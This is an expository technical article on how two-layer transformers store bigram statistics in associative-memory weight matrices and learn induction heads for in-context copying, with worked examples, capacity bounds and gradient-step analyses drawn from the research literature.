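# Global bigram memories and induction heads in two-layer transformers

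## The prediction task and its two sources of information

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Given a text, a transformer assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It can base these probabilities on two sources of information. The first is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which hold regularities of the training text as a whole. The second is the input text, which may contain patterns that hold nowhere else. Global bigram memories and induction heads are simple mechanisms for using these two sources. A global bigram memory stores in the weights how likely one token is to follow another. An induction head copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token in the input.

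The two sources can disagree. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) gives the example "John gave a book to". From the word "to" alone, "the" is a good guess, because "to the" is a common pair in English. If Mary appears earlier in the text, "Mary" may be the better guess, and no table of English word pairs can supply it. In other cases, the context adds information without conflicting with the general word-pair statistics. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) uses the example of texts about Harry Potter, where "Kedavra" often follows "Avada". A model that can copy from context can complete such a pair after it has appeared once in the text.

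### From text to probabilities

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be characters, parts of words or whole words. The set of all possible tokens is the vocabulary. An embedding assigns each token a vector, and many designs add another vector that encodes the token's position. Each position then carries a running sum of vectors, called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and later layers can read what earlier layers wrote.

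Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vectors of that position and every earlier one. The larger the dot product with a position's key, the more of that position's content the head adds to the current position. Feed-forward layers process each position separately.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into one score per vocabulary token, the logit ξ_j for token j. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

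p(j) = exp(ξ_j) / Σ_k exp(ξ_k)

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(j) over many positions, where j is the token that came next at each position. Attention heads use the same softmax to turn their match scores into weights that sum to one.

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, and a bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. Such a model needs no attention. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, only an embedding matrix W_E and an unembedding matrix W_U. Its logits can at best approximate the logarithms of the bigram probabilities. In larger models, feed-forward layers can also store bigram statistics, but a prediction that depends on an earlier token requires attention.

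### A synthetic text with triggers

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, designed an artificial task in which both sources matter and the experimenter can tell, at every position, which of them determines the next token. It uses four probability distributions over the vocabulary:

- π_u gives the first token of a sequence.
- π_b(j|i) gives the probability that token j follows token i. These are the global bigram statistics, the same in all sequences.
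- π_q supplies trigger tokens.
- π_o supplies output tokens.

To generate sequence number n, the procedure takes K distinct triggers q_1, …, q_K and draws an output o_k from π_o for each of them. It then draws the first token from π_u and every later token from the rule p_n(j|i), where i is the current token:

- if i is not a trigger in this sequence, p_n(j|i) = π_b(j|i);
- if i is the trigger q_k, p_n(j|i) = 1 for j = o_k and 0 for every other j.

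The pair q_k o_k is thus an in-context bigram. Within a sequence, o_k always follows q_k, but the pair doesn't help with prediction in the next sequence, where the same trigger gets a new output. Triggers can be fixed, meaning they are the same tokens in every sequence, or random, meaning the procedure draws them from π_q for each sequence.

Take a vocabulary of letters with t as the only trigger, and suppose that its output in one particular sequence is m. The procedure might then generate

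w a t m e n t m

| Position | Current token | Next token | What the prediction needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w | a | stored statistics |
| 2 | a | t | stored statistics |
| 3 | t | m | neither source suffices: m is a fresh draw from π_o |
| 4 | m | e | stored statistics |
| 5 | e | n | stored statistics |
| 6 | n | t | stored statistics |
| 7 | t | m | the context, where m followed t at position 4 |

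No predictor can reliably get position 3 right, so a fair test of in-context prediction starts with a trigger's second occurrence. A model can also guess wrong where the table lists "stored statistics". Many letters can follow e, for example, and the best a model can do there is match π_b.

Whether triggers are fixed or random affects what a model can learn about t from the training data. If t is a fixed trigger, the token after it is never drawn from π_b. Across many sequences, the tokens after t have roughly the distribution π_o, which is what a bigram memory can learn. If triggers are random and t is one of them in a fraction ρ of sequences, the tokens after t have roughly the mixed distribution ρ π_o(j) + (1 − ρ) π_b(j|t). The bigram statistics then still include h, the ordinary English continuation, which competes with the continuation suggested by the context.

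Random triggers also make it uncertain whether a single earlier "t m" means that t is a trigger in this sequence, since m might have followed t by chance. From this pair alone, the odds that t is a trigger are ρ π_o(m) to (1 − ρ) π_b(m|t). An unusual pair such as "t m" is therefore much stronger evidence of a trigger than a common pair such as "t h". Even an ideal predictor will sometimes follow the global statistics when it should have copied.

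### The induction head

The circuit that solves this task was known before the task was introduced. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, analyzed transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. Their one-layer models worked like a bigram table combined with a table of skip-trigrams, patterns "A … B C" in which an earlier A changes the chance that C follows B. Most heads (10 of 12 in the model they measured) already did a crude form of copying, raising the probability of an earlier token at places where general statistics made that token plausible.

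In two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found a more capable mechanism, which they named induction heads. Given a pattern [a, b, ..., a], these second-layer heads attended to b, the token after the earlier a, and raised the probability that b would come next. To check that the heads did not rely on ordinary word statistics, the researchers fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where such statistics could not help. The heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

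The mechanism takes two steps. In the first layer, a previous-token head makes each position attend to the one before it and writes information about that earlier token into the residual stream. In the example, position 4 holds m, and after this step it also holds a record that t came before. In the second layer, the t at position 7 produces a query that matches this record, so the head attends to position 4 and raises the logit of m, the token there. Elhage and colleagues describe the central trick as computing the key from tokens shifted one place back, so that a search for t leads to the token after it.

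In the model of Bietti and colleagues, three weight matrices perform most of the computation. The previous-token matrix W_K^1 makes each position attend to the token before it, and the first layer records that token. The trigger-matching matrix W_K^2 matches the query to this record, and the output matrix W_O^2 turns the attended token into a prediction of that token. The term "induction head" originally referred only to the second-layer head, but it now often refers to the whole circuit.

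Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then followed 34 transformers through training, including much larger ones. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short early phase, after the model had seen between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The models' ability to benefit from long contexts rose sharply during the same phase. Experiments that removed heads supported a causal link in small attention-only models, but the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models was correlational.

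An induction head applies the rule [a, b, ..., a] → b whatever a and b are, so it is not a table of fixed pairs and can in some sense work outside the training distribution. This describes the algorithm, which a trained circuit may implement for some tokens but not for others.

### One layer against two

Bietti and colleagues first tested whether transformers learn the trigger task. They estimated π_u and π_b from the characters of tiny Shakespeare, a small file of Shakespeare's text with 65 distinct characters, and scored the models on the output tokens that the context determines. Two-layer transformers predicted over 99% of these correctly with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones. One-layer transformers reached about 55%.

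In the example sequence, a single layer has no record that a t came before the m. The query at position 7 contains "t" and "position 7", and the key at position 4 contains "m" and "position 4". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that b and the second a initially share no information. The head can easily find the earlier t at position 3, but copying from there yields t. A head that favours frequent or locally surprising tokens will still sometimes copy the right one, because an output token recurs after every occurrence of its trigger and so is often frequent in its sequence. This may account for much of the 55%.

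A small one-layer transformer cannot solve the induction heads task exactly on long inputs, however well it is trained. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer that solves the task exactly on all sequences of length n must satisfy hmp = Ω(n), where h is the number of heads, m the embedding dimension and p the number of bits of precision. Its size, measured by this product, must therefore grow at least in proportion to the input length. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with constant h and m, and with p of order log n, provided the vocabulary has at most n tokens.

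The proof uses a problem from communication theory. Alice holds k bits, Bob holds an index i*, and Alice may send Bob one message, from which he must work out bit i*. Any scheme that always works needs a message of at least k bits. Sanford and colleagues write Alice's bits into a sequence, with a question mark before bit i* and a zero before every other bit. The sequence ends with another question mark, so the correct induction answer there is bit i*.

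A single attention head computes a ratio of sums over positions, and these sums split into a part that depends only on Alice's bits and a part that depends only on Bob's markers. Alice can send her part using a number of bits proportional to hmp, and Bob can then finish the calculation. Since the message needs k bits and n = 2k + 1, hmp has to grow with n. The argument fails with a second layer, because the first layer has already mixed each bit with the marker before it.

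The theorem does not fully explain the 55%. It concerns exact solutions and leaves a constant unspecified, and a single head with 256 dimensions and 32-bit numbers already has hmp above 8,000. On sequences of a few hundred characters, the bound may not rule out a solution, so the experimental failure partly reflects which solutions training finds. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to sequences in which the next token depends on the last k tokens, for any k, whereas earlier work had used three layers.

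Some later papers nevertheless prove that a one-layer transformer learns an induction head when the input at each position also includes the previous token. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) build the input vector at position t by stacking three blocks, for the position, the current token z_t and the previous token z_{t−1}. Chen and colleagues, in the simplified model behind their theory, add a separate embedding of z_{t−1} to that of z_t. In both cases, the input already contains what a first layer would otherwise have to compute. Such proofs can explain how matching and copying develop, or how a feed-forward layer comes to store bigrams, but not how the previous-token head forms.

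### When test sequences differ from training sequences

Suppose a two-layer model was trained on sequences in which t is a fixed trigger, and it learned to complete "w a t m e n t" with m. The test data can differ from the training data in three ways while the rule "repeat what followed the trigger" still holds.

In an output shift, the outputs are different tokens from those in training. For example, if z was never an output in training, the sequence "w a t z e n t z" has a familiar trigger, t, in a familiar position, but the model has to copy z for the first time.

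A trigger shift changes which tokens are triggers. In "w a n m e a n m", the trigger is n instead of t. During training, the token after n was always drawn from π_b, so seeing what followed n once in a sequence gave no extra information about what would follow it the next time.

A position shift moves the triggers to places where they did not occur in training. In the version Kawata and colleagues study, training sequences have equally many irrelevant tokens before the first trigger and between the first output and the second trigger. The original example has two (w a) and two (e n). If the second trigger is at position T, the first output is always at position (T + 1)/2, here position 4. A model can therefore score perfectly on these sequences by attending to that position without matching any tokens, a solution they call a positional shortcut. The shifted sequence "a t m e a n t m" has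 one irrelevant token before the first t and three between the first m and the second t. The second t is still at position 7, but position 4 now holds e, so the shortcut returns e, whereas an induction head would return m. Another form of position shift places the triggers later in a sequence than they appeared in training.

An error under any of these shifts is hard to interpret from the model's output alone. Suppose the model predicts d, a common successor of n in English, after the final n of "w a n m e a n". The second-layer head may have found m and raised its logit, but the stored bigram "n d" outweighed it. Or W_K^2 may never have learned to match n, so the head contributed nothing and the stored bigram determined the prediction. If an experimenter removed the stored bigrams, the model should predict m in the first case, but nothing would favor m in the second. The central question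 is which errors under shift come from stored bigrams outweighing the induction head, and which come from an induction head that never learned to handle the new tokens or positions.

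## How a weight matrix stores bigram statistics

A bigram table holds one number for each pair of a current token and a next token. A transformer needs this table in a form that matrix multiplication can read out. An associative memory is such a form: a weight matrix that stores input-output pairs as a weighted sum of outer products of their embeddings,

W = Σ_{i,j} α_ij v_j u_i^T

Here u_i is the vector of input i, v_j is the vector of output j, and α_ij is the strength of the pair. If u_i has length one, the outer product v_j u_i^T maps u_i to v_j and every vector orthogonal to u_i to zero. Willshaw and colleagues studied a binary version of this idea in 1969, and Kohonen defined a memory as a sum of outer products in 1972, as Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*. Bietti and colleagues used the idea to describe the weights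 of their two-layer transformer.

To read out the strength of a pair, one multiplies W by the two vectors:

v_j^T W u_i = Σ_{k,l} α_kl (v_j · v_l)(u_k · u_i)

If the input vectors are orthonormal (of length one and at right angles to each other) and so are the output vectors, every term vanishes except the one with k = i and l = j, which leaves α_ij. A d-dimensional space can hold only d orthonormal vectors, but random vectors are nearly orthonormal. When their entries are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, each vector has a length of about 1. The dot product of two different vectors is a sum of d random terms that mostly cancel, so its typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.09 for d = 128, the usual dimension in the experiments of Bietti and colleagues.

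Suppose a matrix stores three pairs with strength 1: h follows t, n follows a, and r follows e. Let u_t have dot product 0.1 with u_a and −0.1 with u_e. Among the outputs, let v_h have dot product 0.1 with both v_n and v_r, and let v_n and v_r have dot product −0.1. Then

W u_t = v_h + 0.1 v_n − 0.1 v_r

and the scores after t are 1.00 for h, 0.21 for n and −0.01 for r. The stored pair wins easily. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, illustrate how three pairs can also go wrong. Let u_t have dot product 0.8 with u_a and 0.5 with u_e, and let v_n and v_r have dot product 0.6, with v_h at right angles to both. Now h still scores 1.0, but n scores 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1, so the matrix returns the successor of a when the input is t.

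Random vectors in high dimensions are very unlikely to have overlaps that large, but many small overlaps can add up. With n stored pairs of strength 1, a wrong output's score contains about n products of two overlaps, where each product has size 1/d and a random sign. Their sum has a typical size of √n/d and is the main source of interference when n is large.

### How gradient descent fills in the table

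Lemma 1 of Bietti and colleagues explains how training produces the coefficients α_ij. It assumes fixed embeddings and a single token as input, so the logit of token k after token i is ξ_k = w_U(k)^T W w_E(i), where w_E(i) is the input embedding of i and w_U(k) is the output embedding of k.

For one training example with next token y, the cross-entropy loss is −ξ_y + log Σ_k exp(ξ_k). Its derivative with respect to ξ_k is p̂(k|i), the model's predicted probability, minus 1 if k = y. The derivative of ξ_k with respect to W is the outer product w_U(k) w_E(i)^T. Multiplying the two and averaging over the data gives

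∇L(W) = Σ_i Σ_k π(i) [p̂(k|i) − p(k|i)] w_U(k) w_E(i)^T

where π(i) is the share of positions at which i is the current token and p(k|i) is the true probability that k comes next. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a step of size η adds η π(i) [p(k|i) − p̂(k|i)] to the coefficient of the pair (i, k). Pairs that the model underrates get stronger and pairs that it overrates get weaker.

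An untrained model gives each of 65 characters a probability of about 0.015. If h follows t in 30% of cases, the first step strengthens "t h" in proportion to 0.3 − 0.015 = 0.285. It weakens a pair that never occurs, such as "t x", in proportion to 0.015. The changes shrink as the predictions improve. Because the loss is convex in W, gradient descent with a suitable step size approaches the minimum. If the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, the model's predictions there are close to the true bigram probabilities. Most networks start from a random matrix W_0, which remains part of W but adds little to any one score when d is large.

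The same pattern appears in models trained on natural text. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, prove that early in the training of an attention-only transformer, the output matrix after s steps of size η is approximately sη times a matrix with entries

P(i) P(j|i) − P(i)/|V|

where P(i) is the frequency of token i and |V| the size of the vocabulary. This is the first update of Lemma 1, repeated s times while the predictions are still almost uniform. In their experiments the learned weights matched the formula closely, even beyond the early phase that the theorem covers. Their model gives every token its own coordinate, however, so this result tests how gradients build the table and leaves open how well the table survives in a smaller space of random embeddings.

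### The bigram memory W_F

In the simplified transformer of Bietti and colleagues, the natural place for the global statistics is a linear feed-forward matrix after the second attention layer. They propose the form

W_F = Σ_i Σ_j log π_b(j|i) w_U(j) w_E(i)^T

With orthonormal embeddings, the input w_E(i) produces the logits ξ_j = log π_b(j|i). The softmax exponentiates them, which undoes the logarithm:

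exp(log π_b(j|i)) / Σ_k exp(log π_b(k|i)) = π_b(j|i) / Σ_k π_b(k|i) = π_b(j|i)

The last step holds because the probabilities after i sum to one. Adding the same constant to all logits after i would not change these probabilities, so a trained matrix need not contain these exact numbers. The updates in Lemma 1 sum to zero over the possible next tokens. Training from zero therefore gives likely successors positive coefficients and unlikely ones negative coefficients, whereas the logarithms in the formula are never positive.

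A pair that never occurs would have a log-probability of minus infinity, so the model could never predict it in any context. Wang and Sato therefore replace zero probabilities with a small threshold ε. They also spread the table over two matrices separated by a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of the first matrix detects one current token, and the matching column of the second holds the log-probabilities of the tokens that can follow it.

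The formula for W_F describes what the matrix computes better than it describes the exact entries. Suppose the 65 coefficients for one current token have a typical size of 5, which is the absolute value of the natural log of 0.7%. At d = 128, their spillover onto any one logit is typically 5 × √65/√128, or about 3.6, enough to change the odds between two letters by a factor of more than 30. Training can avoid this error. Sixty-five random vectors in 128 dimensions are linearly independent, so for any table of logits, some matrix produces it exactly, and gradient descent can correct for the overlaps between the vectors.

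To check the predictions of W_F, Bietti and colleagues applied the softmax to the output of W_F alone and measured the KL divergence from the bigram distribution π_b, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. The divergence dropped quickly early in training. Later it rose slightly, possibly because W_F had begun to use signals from the induction head, which also reach its input.

### Inputs that contain more than the current token

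Lemma 1 treats the input as a single embedding, but the residual stream adds other vectors to it. Lemma 2 covers an arbitrary input x:

∇L(W) = Σ_k p(y=k) w_U(k) (μ̂_k − μ_k)^T

Here μ_k is the average input over the examples whose next token is k. The vector μ̂_k is the average of x weighted by p̂(k|x)/p(y=k), so inputs for which the model assigns k a higher probability count more. The gradient depends on the inputs only through these averages, and averaging can remove parts of the input unrelated to the next token.

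Bietti and colleagues illustrate this with the input x = w_E(y) + p_t, where y is the token to predict and p_t is the vector of a random position. All N tokens are equally likely, and W starts at zero. Every predicted probability is then 1/N, so μ̂_k is simply the overall average input. The two averages are

μ_k = w_E(k) + p̄ and μ̂_k = w̄_E + p̄

where p̄ is the average position vector and w̄_E the average token embedding. Subtracting one from the other cancels p̄. After one step of size η the matrix is

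W_1 = (η/N) Σ_k w_U(k) (w_E(k) − w̄_E)^T

After a single step with orthonormal embeddings, the classifier gives the correct token a score of (η/N)(1 − 1/N) and every other token a score of −η/N², regardless of position.

The bigram case works the same way. If the input contains the current token i and an irrelevant position, μ_k is a mixture of the embeddings of the tokens that tend to precede k, plus p̄. Multiplying the weight of w_E(i) in this mixture by p(y=k) gives π(i) p(k|i), the frequency of the bigram (i, k), as in Lemma 1.

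The result depends on two conditions. First, the lemma averages over the whole data distribution. In a finite sample, the position vectors cancel only approximately, and the error is largest for tokens with few examples. Second, the irrelevant part of the input must not help predict the next token. If position or the output of an attention layer does help, it shifts μ_k and the gradient stores it too. Averaging therefore removes only the unpredictive parts of the input, so the gradient can store more than bigram statistics.

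### How many pairs fit

Researchers usually measure capacity by top-1 retrieval, which requires the correct output to score higher than all others for every stored input. With orthogonal embeddings, a d × d matrix can store d pairs. Random embeddings cause some interference between pairs, but Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that the plain sum of outer products can then store a number of pairs proportional to d², up to logarithmic factors.

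Barnfield and colleagues found that the exact threshold for n pairs with Gaussian embeddings is d² = 2n log n. A suitable matrix exists with high probability if d² is above this value, and no matrix works if d² is below it. A rough calculation gives the same threshold. The correct score is about 1, the wrong scores have a typical size of √n/d, and the largest of n such Gaussian numbers is about √(2 log n) times that. Setting this largest wrong score equal to 1 gives d² = 2n log n.

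The plain sum of outer products needs about 8n log n. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) explain the difference in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*. In the plain sum, the correct scores fluctuate as much as the wrong ones, so their average has to be high for even the lowest-scoring pair to be recalled. In the best matrix, the correct scores cluster just above the largest wrong score, so no capacity is wasted on raising scores that are already high enough. At d = 128, the formulas give roughly 350 pairs for the plain sum and 1,160 for the best matrix. The formulas describe very large d, and at the sizes Giorlandino and colleagues tested, trained matrices stored even more pairs than predicted.

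These numbers are optimistic for bigrams, partly because they hold only when every input has a different output. In real text, many tokens share a likely successor, such as a space or "the". If m inputs share an output, that output's score for any other input includes m overlaps of size 1/√d, which add up to about √(m/d). This interference is comparable to the correct output's score of 1 once m is close to d. Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity can be as low as d when outputs are not distinct.

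The second reason is that a bigram memory needs the probabilities of all successors, not just the top one. The bigram table for a vocabulary of N tokens has N² logits, and a table that passes through a d-dimensional space has rank at most d. When N exceeds d, as in most large language models, a matrix can in general only approximate the table. The tiny Shakespeare models don't have this problem because they have 65 tokens and 128 dimensions.

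### Rare pairs

The factor π(i) in Lemma 1 makes frequent tokens count more. The imbalance is large in natural text, where the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k (Zipf's law). Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analyzed this effect for a bigram matrix with separate coordinates for each token and a squared loss. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in the row for token i by 1 − ηπ(i), so a token that is a thousand times rarer needs about a thousand times as many steps.

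Under Zipf's law, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. Sign descent, a common stand-in for Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, changes every entry by the same amount. The number of steps it needs grows only with the square root of vocabulary size. Kunstner and Bach confirmed both predictions on bigrams from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

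When capacity is also short, rare pairs can remain unstored permanently. Cabannes and colleagues compared ways of weighting pairs whose inputs have frequencies proportional to x^(−α), where x is the frequency rank. Weighting each pair by its frequency, as one large-batch gradient step does, gives an error of order d^(−(α−1)/2α). Storing only about the d most frequent pairs, all with equal weight, gives d^(−(α−1)). For α = 2, making d a hundred times larger cuts the error by a factor of about 3 with frequency weighting and 100 with equal weighting. In their simulations, small training steps failed to store rare pairs, while large steps stored them at the risk of erasing pairs stored earlier.

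The optimizer can correct much of this imbalance. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani et al., 2026) studies Muon, which makes the singular values of each update roughly equal, so that the most frequent pairs no longer dominate it. Up to logarithmic factors, one step of ordinary gradient descent recovers about the d^(1/(2α)) most frequent pairs, while one step of Muon recovers about d^(1+1/(2α)). For α = 1.5 and d = 1,000, that is 10 pairs for gradient descent and 10,000 for Muon. Over many steps, in a simplified version of the dynamics, both approach the limit of about d² pairs.

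### What nonlinear layers add

More dimensions cannot remove one limit of a linear matrix. Since W(u_i + u_j) = W u_i + W u_j, the score of any output for a combination of two tokens is a sum of one contribution from each. Write s(a, b) for the score of some output when the input contains a and b. Then

s(a, b) + s(c, d) = s(a, d) + s(c, b)

so an output cannot score high for the combinations (a, b) and (c, d) and low for both (a, d) and (c, b). A pure bigram model never needs such combinations. They become useful when the model has to decide whether to trust a copied token, since that depends on the current token and the copied token together.

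A nonlinear layer can respond to a combination of embeddings. With orthonormal embeddings, a hidden unit that computes ReLU(u_a · x + u_b · x − 1) outputs 1 if x contains both a and b, and 0 if it contains only one. The unit can then add any output vector to the residual stream. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a construction for facts made of a subject, a relation and an answer. The construction uses three hidden units for each subject-answer pair and can retrieve any one of the three parts from the sum of the other two.

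Nonlinear layers also store more single pairs. Nichani and colleagues prove that a feed-forward layer with m hidden units can store about m × d pairs, up to logarithmic factors, so widening the layer increases its capacity even if the embedding dimension d stays the same. Their construction in effect raises the overlaps between inputs to a power k. With k = 3, an overlap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001, while the overlap of an input with itself stays at 1. In their experiments, trained linear and nonlinear memories both followed the predicted scaling.

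### Separate pairs or a geometry of tokens

In all these results on random embeddings, a token's vector is an arbitrary label and the matrix stores the relations between tokens. In most language models, training adjusts the embeddings too, so they could store the relations themselves. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, distinguish two forms of storage. In an associative memory, the score of a token pair (u, v) is Φ(u)^T W Φ(v), with arbitrary embeddings Φ. In the simplest geometric memory, the score is Φ(u)^T Φ(v), and training arranges the embeddings so that related tokens have large dot products.

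Their main experiment used a graph in which many separate paths lead out from one root. The model memorized the graph's edges as bigrams and also trained on complete paths from the root to some of the end points. It then had to produce the paths from the root to other end points. To produce the first step, the model has to work out which of the root's neighbours leads to the given end point. With a lookup table, this would take one lookup per edge along the path. Learning such a chain without intermediate answers to guide training should take time exponential in its length. The models still succeeded on very large graphs. Their embeddings reflected distances in the whole graph, including between nodes that never appeared together.

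Noroozizadeh and colleagues found this geometry even without the path-finding examples, and even where a lookup table would have been just as compact. However, evidence from probes needs careful interpretation. *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026) finds that associative storage can suffice when relations are symmetric, and warns that a geometric pattern may be incidental when several arrangements of the embeddings would work equally well.

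Geometric storage changes the capacity estimates. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that with trained embeddings, the embedding dimension and the number of attention and feed-forward parameters need to grow only logarithmically with the number of subjects. Each subject's embedding is a sum of vectors for its attributes, and the feed-forward layer selects the attribute that the context asks for. The embedding table stores the facts and gains a row for every new subject, so total storage still grows with the number of subjects.

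Frozen random embeddings cannot learn any of the bigram table. If they are nearly orthogonal, the update in Lemma 1 changes the coefficients for each current token almost independently, so learning what follows one token has little effect on the predictions after another. This makes the simplified model easy to interpret, but it also means that the choice to freeze the embeddings partly determines where the bigrams are stored. When the embedding and unembedding matrices are trained, they can hold part of the bigram table, as in Elhage and colleagues' zero-layer transformer, and an update for one token can change the predictions for similar ones. Bietti and colleagues report similar observations in variants closer to standard transformers, so the associative memory account does not depend entirely on freezing. In a pretrained model, though, removing a feed-forward matrix may leave part of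 the bigram table in the embeddings, and editing one stored pair may alter others.

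## How an induction head is built and learned

In the simplified transformer of Bietti and colleagues, the induction head consists of three associative memories, one in each of the matrices W_K^1, W_K^2 and W_O^2. These memories pair positions with positions and tokens with relabeled copies of themselves, and none of them links a particular trigger to a particular output. The bigram memory W_F instead pairs each token with its likely successors.

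### Three associative memories

The construction is

W_K^1 = Σ_{t≥2} p_t p_{t−1}^T

W_K^2 = Σ_{k∈Q} w_E(k) (Φ_1 w_E(k))^T

W_O^2 = Σ_k w_U(k) (W_V^2 w_E(k))^T

Here p_t is the vector of position t, and Q is the set of tokens that can be triggers. The matrix Φ_1 = W_O^1 W_V^1 transforms what the first layer copies, and W_V^2 does the same for the second layer. Both are fixed random matrices. The score x^T W_K x' determines how strongly a position with content x attends to a position with content x'.

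Take the sequence "w a t m e n t", which should continue with m. In the first layer, position 4 has a score of p_4^T W_K^1 p_3 = 1 with position 3 and about 0 with positions 1, 2 and 4. If the attention is sharp, the head copies the content of position 3, transforms it with Φ_1 and adds the result to position 4, which then holds

w_E(m) + p_4 + Φ_1(w_E(t) + p_3)

The same happens at every other position, except that position 1 has no predecessor and attends to itself. In the second layer, the final t is the query, and W_K^2 pairs w_E(t) with Φ_1 w_E(t):

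| Position | Current token | Token in the first layer's record | Score with the final t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w | w | 0 |
| 2 | a | w | 0 |
| 3 | t | a | 0 |
| 4 | m | t | 1 |
| 5 | e | m | 0 |
| 6 | n | e | 0 |
| 7 | t | n | 0 |

The second head therefore attends to position 4. It applies W_V^2 to the content there, and W_O^2 maps W_V^2 w_E(m) to w_U(m), which raises the logit of m. The other vectors at position 4 are nearly orthogonal to the inputs stored in W_O^2, so they add little noise.

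With a score of 1 against 0 for the other six positions, the softmax would give position 4 only e/(e + 6), or 31%, of the attention. Multiplying W_K^2 by 5 raises this to 96%. In a sequence of 256 tokens, however, the same factor gives only 37%, and reaching 99% takes a factor of 10. Training therefore has to find the right pairs and also give them large enough weights.

### Why some matrices stay random

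Bietti and colleagues freeze the token, position and output embeddings at random values, along with W_V^1, W_O^1 and W_V^2. They set both query matrices to the identity. They train only W_K^1, W_K^2, W_O^2 and W_F.

The random matrices relabel the vectors they multiply. When the entries of a d × d matrix W are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, Wx has about the same length as x but is nearly orthogonal to it. The vector w_E(t) can then stand for "t is here" and Φ_1 w_E(t) for "t came just before". If Φ_1 were the identity, position 4 would hold w_E(m) + w_E(t), which doesn't show which token is the current one. A search for t would match positions 3 and 7 as well as position 4, and the head would copy t along with m.

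In a standard transformer, the attention scores depend on the product W_K^T W_Q, so many different choices of W_K and W_Q give the same scores. Fixing the query matrices W_Q removes this redundancy and lets researchers read the stored pairs from W_K alone.

These choices make the task easier because the first layer writes a distinguishable record from the start, and training only has to learn which position to copy from. The problem is still nonlinear, because the attention scores pass through a softmax and the resulting weights multiply the output of W_O^2. Initially, all attention scores are close to zero, so each position attends about equally to itself and all earlier positions.

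### Three gradient steps

In their Theorem 3, Bietti and colleagues show that one gradient step on each matrix, in the order W_O^2, W_K^2, W_K^1, can recover the construction when all three matrices start at zero. Each training sequence has T tokens and ends at the second occurrence of its only trigger, and the loss is computed only on the prediction at that position. All N tokens are equally likely as triggers, as outputs and as successors of any other token.

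W_O^2 learns while the second layer still averages over the whole sequence. If the correct answer is m, then m must already have followed the trigger once, while the other positions have the same distribution as in any other sequence. With 256 tokens and 65 equally likely letters, m appears about four times by chance, and about five times when it is the answer. One extra occurrence is far too little to identify the answer in a single sequence. Averaged over all sequences, however, it is the main difference between inputs with different answers, and by Lemma 2 the gradient stores this difference. After a step of size η, the correct pair has a score of

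α = η/(NT)

and wrong pairs have scores of order η/(N²T). The model's predictions remain close to chance.

This step also stores an unwanted pair. The first layer's averaged records also contain m, as Φ_1 w_E(m), so W_O^2 links that vector to the prediction m with strength τη/(NT). Here τ is the expected sum of 1/t from the first output to the end of the sequence. If the first output comes halfway through a long sequence, τ is about 0.7, so the unwanted link is almost as strong as the correct one. Bietti and colleagues suggest that training may remove this link once attention focuses on the right tokens.

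W_K^2 can now learn because some positions have become more useful than others. The content of a position that holds the answer raises the correct logit, so the gradient increases attention to such positions by linking the query to what distinguishes their first-layer records from the average record. In "w a t m e n t", the untrained first layer gives every token up to a position an equal share of that position's record. The trigger t therefore has a share of 1/4 at position 4, which holds the answer m, compared with an average of 0.18 over all seven positions. This difference leads the gradient to link the query t to the record of t. The shares at positions 3 and 7 are even larger, but those positions hold t, which does not raise the logit of m.

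For longer sequences, this difference is of order 1/T if the first output tends to come near the middle. The correct pair in W_K^2 then has a score of order αη/(NT²), while the proof bounds the errors by a term of order αη/N². This learning signal is certain to exceed the error bound only if N is much larger than T². For T = 256, that requires a vocabulary well above 65,536 tokens. The experiments use 65, so the proof's error estimate does not cover them. Bietti and colleagues call the bound crude and expect a finer analysis to reduce it.

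W_K^1 learns last. With the first layer still averaging, every position from the first trigger onward has some record of t, so the second layer attends to all of them. The model is then likely to predict t itself. The gradient strengthens attention from a position that holds the answer to the position that holds the trigger, which is always the one before. The score for attending from position t to position t − 1 becomes approximately

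ηαα′ P(t_q = t − 1)/(Tt)

where α′ is the strength of the correct pair in W_K^2 and t_q is the position of the first trigger. The errors are of order ηαα′/(NTt), so the probability P(t_q = t − 1) has to be well above 1/N. The factor 1/t weakens the association at late positions. Wang and Sato repeat the derivation with relative position vectors, for which a single association with "one place back" serves all positions.

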